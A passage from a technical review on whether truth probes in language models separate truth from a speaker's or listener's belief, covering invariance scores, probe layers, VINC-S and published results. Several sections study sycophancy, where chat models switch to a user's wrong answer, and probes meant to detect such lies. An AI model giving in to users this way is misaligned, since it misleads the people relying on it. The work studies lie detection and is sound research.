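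A feature can also have a small score despite a sizeable belief component, because the score uses variances, which square the size of each component. Suppose a feature mixes truth and the speaker's belief in a ratio of four to one, truth and belief vary equally, and each speaker believes exactly what the other disbelieves. The feature's interaction variance is then one-sixteenth of its claim variance, and it scores only 0.06.

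Conversely, an interaction can arise without belief. Suppose the feature's value is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one when Tom is the speaker, but 0.5 and −0.5 when Maria is. The feature then scores 0.1, although switching to Maria only shrank the gap between true and false claims, regardless of her opinions. Because the researcher wrote the speakers' views, they can check whether $\gamma_{cs}$ is positive where a speaker accepts a claim and negative where the speaker rejects it.

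### Four claims and two speakers

This example uses four claims that differ in who could know them. The first is true and popular, the second is false and popular, like "Bats are blind", and the third is true but little known. The fourth is true but beyond human inquiry, meaning that no person could establish it even with ample information and time, though we assume the model has worked it out. Tom is well informed, and Maria is wrong about everything. The readings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

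| Claim | Speaker's belief (Tom) | Speaker's belief (Maria) | Truth | Idealized informed human | Popular opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and popular | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| False and popular | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| True and little known | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| True but beyond human inquiry | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last three features have one column each because they read the same for both speakers. For the speaker's belief, the mean of all eight readings is 0.519. Tom's readings average 0.713 and Maria's 0.325, so the speaker effects are plus and minus 0.194. The row for the false, popular claim averages 0.475, a claim effect of −0.044. Adding the mean, Tom's effect and the claim's effect gives 0.669, but the actual reading in that cell is 0.05, which leaves an interaction of −0.619. Doing the same for every cell and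 averaging the squares gives these variances:

| Feature | Claim variance | Speaker variance | Interaction variance | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | 0.0007 | 0.0375 | 0.1286 | 0.99 |
| Truth | 0.1729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idealized informed human | 0.1602 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Popular opinion | 0.1180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score separates the speaker's belief from truth, popular opinion and the idealized human by a wide margin, but it cannot rank those three. Popular opinion gets two of the four claims badly wrong compared with truth, and the idealized human differs from truth on the last claim, but these differences are in the claim effects, which the score does not measure.

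The wide margin depends on how much Tom and Maria disagree. Suppose the readings are all 0 or 1, with equal numbers of each for both speakers. A feature that tracks only the speaker's belief then scores 0.05 if the speakers disagree on 5 per cent of claims, and 1 if they disagree on every claim. Almost any belief feature would therefore pass a test that used random facts and two ordinary people, since they would agree on most of the facts.

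### Constants and noise

A feature that gives the same reading for everything never changes with the speaker, so it trivially passes any test of invariance. Its score is zero divided by zero, and a little noise can make it any number. Candidate features therefore also need a minimum claim variance. Hänni proposed similar conditions for finding conserved quantities, such as energy, in a model trained on physics. The feature should stay constant as a system evolves but vary between systems.

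No theory determines the minimum variance. On the probability scale, 0.01 would be a lenient choice, which corresponds to the feature typically varying by about 0.1 from its average. Doubling a probe's weights quadruples the variance of its raw scores, so raw scores first need a common scale, such as the feature's spread over a large set of ordinary sentences. The claims must also include both true and false ones, because a truth feature would look constant if they were all true. Negating a random half of the claims ensures this without labels, since about half of the resulting claims will be false however many were false originally.

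The other practical problem is that, with only one reading per cell, the interaction includes noise from the wording. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) analyses a larger table of the same kind and notes that, for this reason, its highest-order interaction cannot be separated from residual error. Suppose that changes of wording alone move each reading by about 0.1. In the four-claim example, the perfectly invariant truth feature would then score about 0.02 instead of 0. Averaging six paraphrases per cell would reduce that score to below 0.004. For a weak feature whose true claim variance is only 0.01, the same noise would produce a score of about 0.21 with one reading per cell and about 0.06 with six.

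Researchers can thus use paraphrases both to reduce the noise and to measure it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' English, suggests six to ten wordings that two experts have checked for equivalence. The estimated error will be too large if some wordings change the task, and too small if the wordings are nearly identical. Researchers should use the same set for every speaker, so that the effect of a wording on a claim cancels when they compare speakers.

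Houghton and colleagues removed noise by splitting their observations into two halves and estimating every component separately in each. To apply this to the invariance test, one can make two tables from different paraphrases, multiply the two estimates of $\gamma_{cs}$ in each cell and average the products. Noise that differs between the halves averages out to zero, while a real interaction appears in both and remains in the average.

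Even then, the interaction should not be expected to be exactly zero. In small networks with a standard nonlinear activation function, Houghton and colleagues found a slight interaction even though the artificial language they trained on contained none. It was distinguishable from zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Networks without the nonlinearity could not produce an interaction. A truth feature that sensibly treats a speaker's word as evidence will also have some interaction. Suppose its log-odds start at 3 for true claims and −3 for false ones, and the model treats each of two mirror-image speakers as right 60 per cent of the time. Exactly one of them is right about each claim, so they cannot both be that accurate, but the model can still treat them that way because they appear in separate texts. The feature should then score about 0.02. If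 the model treats each speaker as right 90 per cent of the time, the score rises to 0.35. Speakers who seem reliable can therefore make a good truth feature look like a poor one.

A fixed cut-off such as 0.05 would ignore all of this. A better comparison is a placebo table, in which the wording of the attribution or the name differs between columns but the views are the same in every column. The placebo score shows how large the ratio gets when nobody's opinion changes. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, shows why such a baseline is needed. Hung elicited models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five question formats, and computed a ratio of the same form to find how far each model's preferences depended on the format. The ratio was 87.6 per cent. Simulated data with the same design but no effect of format gave ratios with a 95th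 percentile of 36.5 per cent, so a result of 30 per cent would have been consistent with format having no effect.

A low-noise feature may still track something other than truth. In Kishore's simulated data, the automatic grades were highly consistent and agreed well with human grades, but they were biased towards longer answers, and none of the consistency measures revealed this bias. The bare claim has the same words in every column, so a feature that responds to a quirk of the wording can have a perfect invariance score and plenty of claim variance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this in labelled claims by training a classifier to predict truth from short word sequences alone. On most of the standard truth datasets, the classifier did little better than chance. A researcher without labels could train the same kind of classifier to predict the candidate's readings. If it succeeds on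 new claims, the candidate may be responding to the wording.

### Which layer and which token

A probe reads one layer at one token, and the results can depend on both. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they scored false negated sentences higher than true negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Truth directions for arithmetic emerged in later layers than those for simple facts, and no single layer was best for all tasks. Every cell of the invariance table combines an affirmed and a denied text, so a probe from an early layer could give meaningless readings.

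Early layers pose another risk that is specific to this test. At the last token of the bare claim, the model may not yet have combined the claim with information about the speaker. If it hasn't, every feature will look invariant. Houghton and colleagues found that interaction made up less than 1 per cent of the structure they measured at the input to their models and between 5 and 24 per cent deeper in the models.

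The remedy is a positive control, a probe for the speaker's belief fitted at the same layer and token. The researcher wrote each speaker's views on the claims and can use them as labels. This control should have an invariance score near 1 on new claims. If it doesn't, a low score for another candidate at that layer is no evidence that the candidate stays fixed when the speaker changes. A sensible range of layers is one where both this control and a labelled truth probe work. EleutherAI chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95 per cent of its best improvement over guessing. But a researcher who wants to rule out belief features should report the score at every usable layer, since a feature might stay fixed across speakers at layer 12 and change with the speaker at layer 20.

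Poulis and colleagues read the full-stop token at the end of each statement. They found that an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns, so any such instruction has to be the same in every column.

### Building invariance into the search

A researcher could also look for an invariant feature from the start. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, shows how to do this with paraphrases. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four properties it rewards. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction of length 1, so that $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$ is the score of an activation $\mathbf{x}$. The variance of the difference between two scores equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the gap between the scores of an affirmed claim and its denial varies a lot along some direction, both scores therefore tend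 to vary there and to move in opposite ways. That is a form of negation consistency, which CCS obtains through its loss instead. Let $\bar X^+$ hold each affirmed claim's activation averaged over its paraphrases, $\bar X^-$ the same for the denials, and $X_i^+$ and $X_i^-$ the separate paraphrases of claim $i$. The properties then become four matrices:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{var}} &= \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-),\\
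A_{\text{inv}} &= -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^-)\big],\\
A_{\text{neg}} &= -\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+,\bar X^-) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-,\bar X^+),\\
A_{\text{sup}} &= \mathrm{Cov}\big([\bar{\mathbf{x}}_T \;\; \bar{\mathbf{x}}_F]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The last one uses the average activations of claims labelled true and false, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_T$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_F$, and is optional. VINC-S adds the matrices with non-negative weights,

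$$A = a A_{\text{var}} + b A_{\text{inv}} + g A_{\text{neg}} + h A_{\text{sup}},$$

and looks for the $\mathbf{w}$ that maximizes $\mathbf{w}^T A\,\mathbf{w}$ subject to $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{w} = 1$. The constraint prevents the trivial solution of making $\mathbf{w}$ ever longer. Setting the derivative of $\mathbf{w}^T A\,\mathbf{w} - \lambda(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{w} - 1)$ to zero gives

$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda\mathbf{w},$$

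so the solution is an eigenvector of $A$, a direction that the matrix only stretches. At such a direction the objective equals $\lambda$, which means that the best one has the largest eigenvalue. It must be the most positive eigenvalue and not the largest in size, because the penalty for variation between paraphrases can make some eigenvalues negative. As with CCS, $\mathbf{w}$ and $-\mathbf{w}$ do equally well, and EleutherAI used labels to decide which end means "true".

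Speaker variants can replace paraphrases if the researcher first subtracts each speaker's average activation, separately for the affirmed and denied texts. Let $X_i^+$ hold the activations for affirmed claim $i$ with each speaker. Without the subtraction, its covariance would include the uniform offsets that the invariance score ignores. The subtraction removes them and leaves only the interaction between speaker and claim to penalize. EleutherAI took a comparable step when it erased linear information about which paraphrase a text used. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) provides software that includes VINC, the unsupervised version, so a researcher could try the speaker variant without writing the search from scratch. No published experiment appears to have done so.

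Suppose, as a toy case, that truth and the speaker's belief lie along separate, uncorrelated directions. Across claims, truth has a variance of 1 and the speaker's belief, averaged over speakers who share many views, has a variance of 2. Between speakers, truth does not vary and the speaker's belief has a variance of 2. With $a = 1$ and only the variance and invariance terms, the eigenvalues are 1 for truth and $2 - 2b$ for the speaker's belief, so the search returns the belief feature if $b$ is below 0.5 and the truth feature if it is above. If we add popular opinion, with a variance of 1.5 across claims and none between speakers, its eigenvalue is 1.5 for any $b$, so the search never returns truth. A strong enough penalty removes the features that follow the speaker, but the search then returns whichever remaining feature varies most across claims.

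The results with paraphrases were weak. On the "quirky" models that answer wrongly when Bob's name appears, the best settings of VINC-S had an average AUROC of 0.648, so a true answer outscored a false one in about 65 of every 100 random pairs. The simple difference between average activations scored 0.63, and a method that uses only variance and negation consistency scored 0.611. The small gain is hard to credit to invariance, since all the settings that included variance and left out negation consistency did about equally well. The experiment was also limited because the probes read the model at the answer token, whereas the model's training had concerned the end of the prompt. Paraphrasing also doesn't change whose belief is involved, so a feature for what Bob thinks should be just as stable across paraphrases as a truth feature, and there was little reason to expect the penalty to separate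 them.

### How many speakers

Two speakers can fail to expose a feature that depends on the speaker. Suppose a model represents two traits of a speaker, trust in doctors, $m_s$, and loyalty to a political party, $p_s$. Some health claims have the support of both doctors and the party, marked $q_c = 1$, and an equal number have the support of neither, marked $q_c = -1$. A candidate feature combines the truth of the claim, $t_c$, with the two traits:

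$$f(c,s) = t_c + (w_1 m_s + w_2 p_s)\,q_c.$$

A belief feature $w_1 m_s + w_2 p_s$ is invariant only if it has the same value for every speaker $s$. If Maria has neither trait, $(0,0)$, and Tom has both, $(1,1)$, their values match only when $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. This rules out many belief features, but not the one with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, which equals zero for both people. Adding Alice, who trusts doctors and has no party, $(1,0)$, also requires $w_1 = 0$, so $w_2$ must be zero too. Comparing $S$ speakers gives at most $S - 1$ independent conditions, so ruling out every nonzero combination of $k$ traits takes at least $k + 1$ speakers.

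*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) arrived at the same kind of threshold for a related problem in machine learning, which is how to train classifiers that keep working when conditions change. Its method trains on data from several environments, such as sets of images in which colour predicts the label to different degrees, and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The paper shows that, in a linear setting, each sufficiently different environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Random subsets of a single dataset do not count as different environments. By analogy, ten invented speakers with different names but the same outlook would not count as ten speakers.

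*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out when invariant risk minimization succeeds. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that changes with the environment. If the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$, and the data are linear and not degenerate, any solution with a usable classifier ignores the changeable features. If $E$ is at most $d_e$ and the environments' average feature values are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the invariance condition while relying on changeable features. That solution has a lower training error than the intended one, so optimization favors it. These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so the failure does not come from small samples.

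The analogy with speakers is imperfect, because invariant risk minimization uses labels and requires a stable relation between features and labels, while the invariance score requires a stable reading. The same counting argument applies to both, but nobody knows how many independent traits a language model uses to represent people, so nobody can say whether 5 speakers are enough or 500 too few. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, far fewer than their theorem requires. More environments may not help if the objective is faulty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a simple case in which two environments contain all the information needed to identify the invariant predictors, but a practical version of the method still fails because its definition of invariance is too loose.

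Without a known number, the researcher can add speakers who differ in new ways, such as religion, profession, country or century, and check whether a candidate's score rises. It also helps to keep one kind of speaker out of the analysis until the end. Generalizing from a low score for Maria, Tom and Alice to all speakers treats those three as a sample, and a sample of three gives a poor estimate of variation. In Kishore's simulated example, three models graded 120 answers, and the 95 per cent interval for the variance of their uniform offsets ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the interaction between models and answers was much narrower, 0.126 to 0.191, because every answer contributes information about it. Adding claims can make the invariance score precise for the speakers in the table, but it does not make those speakers more representative.

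### Filtering features and training for invariance

The number of speakers matters more in a search than in a filter, because a search can choose a direction that fits the particular speakers tested. For $C$ claims and $S$ speakers, the interactions in the activations span at most $(C-1)(S-1)$ dimensions, which is 99 for 100 claims and two speakers. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions at each layer, so at least 3,997 dimensions remain in which every direction has an interaction of exactly zero on those texts. Many of these directions may still follow the speaker on a new claim. With 100 claims, it would take at least 43 speakers to rule out every such direction.

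The problem is worse for nonlinear probes. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear predictor that matches the ideal invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, but relies on changeable features in sufficiently different environments. When the correlation between those features and the label reverses, the predictor is wrong almost every time. Testing it on more data from the training environments would be very unlikely to reveal this flaw.

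Such accidents are less likely with a filter, because the candidates exist before the researcher introduces any speakers and so have not been fitted to Maria and Tom. A feature like trust minus loyalty can still pass, but only if the model or the earlier search happened to produce that exact balance. With many candidates, a few will pass by luck. If each of 1,000 belief features had a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, about ten would remain, which is a reason to test the remaining features again on new claims and new speakers.

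Filtering can only keep features that the search found. If CCS returns a mixture of truth and the speaker's belief, the filter discards it, even though a small rotation of the probe might have removed the speaker's belief. It is then reasonable to train a probe for invariance on some of the speakers and claims, freeze it, and filter it on the rest along with the other candidates.

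## What features do when the speaker or the listener changes

No published experiment appears to have tested a probe for the speaker's belief, the invariance test's positive control, on a full table of claims and speakers. Several have recorded how truth probes respond to changes in what a person in the text thinks or what the model's conversation partner says.

A probe's reading can change when the speaker or listener changes, for four reasons. The probe may read a belief feature. What the person says may be evidence about whether the claim is true, in which case a truth feature should change too. The new text may have changed the task, so that the same words make a different claim or call for a different kind of answer. Or the probe may be fragile, separating true from false on texts like its training data but measuring something else on other texts. Most published results fit more than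 one of these explanations.

### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments in 2023, on three models that are now old: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The prompt described Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and said that everyone agreed with her and copied her answers. It then gave a review and Alice's opinion on whether it was positive or negative, an opinion the researchers had picked at random. The text ended with either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and the two versions formed the contrast pair.

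The researchers fitted CCS and two simpler label-free methods to the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. One mention of her opinion produced a clear effect in Chinchilla and the plain T5, but the instruction-trained T5 showed an equally clear effect only after several emphatic repetitions.

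The activations still contained the sentiment of the review. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, the points separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by sentiment. The label-free methods had found the more prominent of the two features. The researchers fitted new probes to the texts that mentioned Alice, so they did not run the invariance test, which requires checking whether the reading of a probe fitted to texts without her changes when she is added.

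It is also unclear what the probes detected. The researchers mention word matching as a possibility, and the prompt allows two more explanations. It calls Alice an expert, so her opinion is evidence about the review. Everyone also copies her, so "I think it is positive" is a likely ending whenever she thinks the review is positive, and a feature that tracks how likely the text is would also follow her opinion.

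If a tester froze one of these probes and reversed all of Alice's opinions, each review's two readings would average zero, because the probe reads 1 for "the review is positive" when she likes it and −1 when she doesn't. All the variation would then be interaction, and the invariance score would be 1. A detector of matching words would also score 1. The test would correctly filter out both features, because neither tracks truth. But this result would not show that the test can detect beliefs, since the probe might only be matching words.

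Two changes would separate these explanations, though neither comes from a published experiment. The first is to write "Alice loved it", which expresses her opinion without using either label. The second is to put opposing opinions from Alice and Tom in every text and change only who speaks the final sentence. Each ending then matches one earlier word no matter who speaks, but a feature for the speaker's belief should still reverse when the speaker changes. The order of the two opinions also has to vary, in case the probe matches whichever of the two words came last.

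### An opinion that Alice never states

In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the task was to say which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt began with three worked examples, in which Alice named the right topic for an album but the wrong one for two companies. It explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". The prompt did not state Alice's view of the final text, which ended with either "Alice says 'Choice 1'" or "Alice says 'Choice 2'".

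Half of the test texts were about companies. The 50 CCS probes fitted to Chinchilla differed only in their random starting weights. They did well on other topics, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. On the instruction-trained T5, accuracy stayed high for both companies and other topics. On the plain T5, CCS seems mainly to have learned to tell companies from everything else.

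Simple word matching cannot explain the Chinchilla result, because the prompt contains no opinion about the final text that a feature could match. But the contrast pair ends with a claim about what Alice says. If she avoids the word "company", then "Alice says 'Choice 2'" is the more accurate report whenever choice 2 is the wrong topic, so a truth feature read at that point should track her answer. Alice also avoids the word deliberately rather than being mistaken about the topic, so even a feature that predicts her answers perfectly need not track what she believes. The most natural explanation is that the prompt changed the task from identifying the topic to predicting Alice's answer. A test for a belief feature would need to give Alice a sincere mistaken belief and apply the probe to a separate sentence, such as "The text is about a company".

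### Decoding what a character believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories that avoid most of these problems. In one, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only when she sees the swap. The narrator says what is in the pitcher, so her belief is not evidence about the milk.

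Zhu and colleagues trained two linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one to predict whether the claim was true in the story and the other to predict whether the main character believed it. Attention heads are components that move information from one token to another. The truth probes were accurate at many heads, especially in the middle layers. Most of the belief probes did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on validation data.

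The stories would make a good positive control for the invariance test, with one column for versions in which the character sees the change and another for versions in which the character doesn't. A perfect belief probe would score 1 and a perfect truth probe 0, but the scores of imperfect probes would be closer together. If readings were yes or no and errors were independent between the two columns, a belief probe with 80 per cent accuracy would score 0.68 and an equally accurate truth probe 0.32. The choice of head also matters, because for most heads the test could not have detected a belief feature.

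Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations of the best heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The joint direction in the table pushes towards "the character believes this, but it is false".

| Model and intervention | Correct when the character's belief is true | Correct when it is false | Correct on both versions |
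|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, away from "it is true in the story" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

On Mistral, the joint direction nearly doubled the share of stories in which the model got both versions right. On DeepSeek, it changed that share by one percentage point, because the model did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The direction could have produced this result by making the model more likely to answer that characters are mistaken in general. The direction clearly affects the answers, but the evidence that it represents a particular character's belief is stronger for Mistral.

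Later work suggests that probes for other people's beliefs are fragile. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of the all-knowing reader's view are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with the prompt, even when the change should not matter. A belief probe might therefore fail the invariance test partly because of wording, which is another reason to include several paraphrases in the positive control. Stability alone also does not show that a feature tracks truth about the world, because the more stable representation in these models was of what is true in the story.

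### A professor's answer to a maths problem

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of methods. It tests whether methods for extracting true answers still work when a text has another feature more prominent than truth. The table lists the main methods. The researchers also tested random probes as a baseline, and probes and prompts with correct labels as a ceiling.

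| Method | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | How strongly the model prefers "True" to "False" as the next word |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, after examples that the model labelled itself over several rounds |
| CCS | A probe that minimizes the CCS loss |
| PCA | The direction along which contrast pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe fitted to labelled comparisons of which number is larger |
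| CCS with easy labels | A probe that minimizes the CCS loss and the error on the easy labels together |
| Consensus ensemble | A sum of 128 or 256 probes, with the sign flipped for any that mostly disagree with the running total |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | A sum of the same probes, weighted by how well each does on the easy labels |

In the maths test, Llama 3.1 8B was given a school-level word problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had to judge which was better. The altered prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Most methods' accuracy changed by less than 5 points when exclamation marks and other punctuation were added to one solution, and by less than 2 points when its tense was changed.

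Canavan and colleagues attribute the difference to the professor's opinion being more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. But the professor's opinion is also better evidence about the answer. Suppose the model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.8 on every problem and assumes that professors are right 90 per cent of the time. When the professor endorses the wrong solution, the model's probability for the correct one should fall to 0.31. A probe that tracked this estimate perfectly would drop from 100 to 50 per cent accuracy, because the professor endorses the wrong solution half the time. The loss of accuracy could therefore come from a belief feature or from a truth feature that responds to testimony. A tester could distinguish the two by telling the model that the professor is right only half the time and checking whether the probe stops following the professor's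 answers. A probe that kept following them would be suspect, although small models often ignore such statements.

### Features that belong to the claim

The political-statement test involved no change of speaker. Canavan and colleagues used comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and for left or right leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except ensembles of PCA directions still matched leaning better.

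Reader comments from news sites gave a similar result. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting picked out toxic comments at least as well as sexually explicit ones. The invariance test could miss such features because a claim's politics, tone and wording stay the same whoever repeats it.

For a third data set, the researchers used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted the value judgements to score near the middle, and measured this with relative confidence, the share of the scores' total variance that comes from variation among the maths scores. It is 50 per cent when the two sets of scores have identical distributions and approaches 100 per cent when the value-judgement scores cluster in the middle. Several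 methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent.

In a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its scores therefore behaved like a fixed-believer feature for one political group's views, although prompting measures the model's output, not an internal feature. A probe that detected such views from the activations would pass a change-of-speaker test as easily as a probe for popular opinion.

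### Attempts to repair label-free probes

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix in 2024 called cluster normalization (Cluster-Norm). It groups contrast pairs with similar activations and subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations within each group, whereas CCS subtracts averages over all the texts. Suppose an affirmed text scores $t + a\,o$, where $t$ is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, $o$ is 1 if Alice agrees with the claim and −1 if she doesn't, and $a$ is the strength of her influence. Across all texts, $a\,o$ averages zero, so ordinary normalization doesn't remove it. Among the texts where Alice agrees, the average score is $a$, and subtracting it leaves only $t$.

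This works if the groups line up with Alice's opinion and each contains equal numbers of true and false claims. If the groups lined up with truth, the subtraction would remove the truth feature. When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the maths problems with the professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA. They did not run it on their full set of tests. The result doesn't show why it failed, but the most obvious way to group the maths problems may not be by whom the professor supports.

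Ensembles assume that truth is among the directions a search finds, though perhaps not the most prominent one. The easy-weighted version is also a hybrid method, because it uses labels on easy questions to weight directions found without labels. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), with AUROC measured on the easy data, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. On political statements, only ensembles of PCA directions followed accuracy more than political leaning. The other hybrid method, which fits one probe to both the CCS loss and the easy labels, followed leaning more than accuracy. The ensembles did not help in the same way with the reader comments.

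Labelled easy examples helped more when the training data were unbalanced. In a test on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, and the task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. A probe fitted only to the easy labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. It did better because it did not use the unbalanced data. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67.

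The invariance filter discards mixtures of truth and the speaker's belief, so it would be better to test each direction in an ensemble separately and combine only the ones that pass.

### Following a frozen probe after the user replies

Tran studied listeners more directly. In the October 2026 experiments, models answered short trivia questions, and the user then asked again, agreed, proposed a wrong answer or supplied the correct one. A frozen probe, fitted to predict whether the first answer was right, scored that answer and the one the model gave after the user's reply.

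The most informative cases are those where the model was wrong both times. On the questions used to fit the probe, its output rose in these cases for all 24 combinations of model and data set, both when the user asked again and when the user agreed. Because a probe can memorize its training questions, Tran repeated the analysis on trivia questions not used to fit the probe. The probe's output ranges from 0 to 1, and the table shows its average change.

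| Model | User asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.201 | 0.119 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.100 | 0.117 |

Mistral-7B and Phi-4 moved in the negative direction, and for Qwen2-7B both intervals included zero. The general pattern on the fitted questions therefore came largely from a fragile probe. The evidence for a rise is strong only for Qwen2.5-7B, though there is some for Llama-3-8B.

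When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 67 of the 81 wrong answers stayed word for word the same, so in most cases the probe's score did not rise because the claim had changed. The request gave no opinion about the answer and almost no evidence for it, yet it raised the score by practically the same amount as agreement, which gave both. A feature for the listener's belief, or a truth feature that responded to the listener's testimony, should have risen more when the listener agreed. Tran concludes that higher scores go with answers the model keeps. Repetition may be part of the reason, because the conversation already contains the first answer when the model gives the second.

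The same probe performed worse at its original task after users argued for a wrong answer, with its AUROC on held-out questions falling from 0.848 to 0.649. In a related analysis, its output dropped by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. That drop alone is consistent with a truth feature, since the new answer was wrong. An invariance test should therefore fix the claim in advance, append it to each version of the conversation, and compare readings on that claim rather than on the model's own answers.

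Tran also describes *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, 2026), in which two language models worked together on a task through dialogue. One model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition was true. A partner in a collaborative task often knows something useful, so a feature that tracks truth should shift too. Varying how much the partner can see, while keeping its assertion the same, would help distinguish a feature that responds to evidence from one that tracks the partner's belief.

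### Agreement with expert users

Chat models often give in to users who disagree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe fitted to ordinary truths could detect it. They recorded a model's answers to science and maths questions, then asked the questions again. This time the user had an invented biography, such as a mathematician with a doctorate, and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

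In the chat model Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements, but were close to chance on sycophantic lies. The failure was milder in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training, called post-training, that turns them into assistants. Probes fitted to the first four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B and 8B base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. The probe directions for sycophancy and for other truths were also less alike after post-training.

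Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. This assumes that the model still believes its first answer when it gives the second. If a mathematician's disagreement changed the model's estimate, then the new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe should give it a high score. Post-training may also have taught the models to give more weight to what expert users say, which would lower the transfer without changing what the truth direction measures. The experiment can't fully separate this explanation from theirs, because the change of answer is part of how lies are defined in the data set.

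A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on every one, including sycophancy, so a poor result from one probe doesn't show that the activations lack a more general direction. But general directions may affect the model's answers less than specific ones do. Adjusting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, while adjusting them along a general direction lowered it by 0.07. A search for a direction that performs well with every speaker might likewise return a mixture that discriminates well but has little effect on the model's answers.

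### Instructions and preceding sentences

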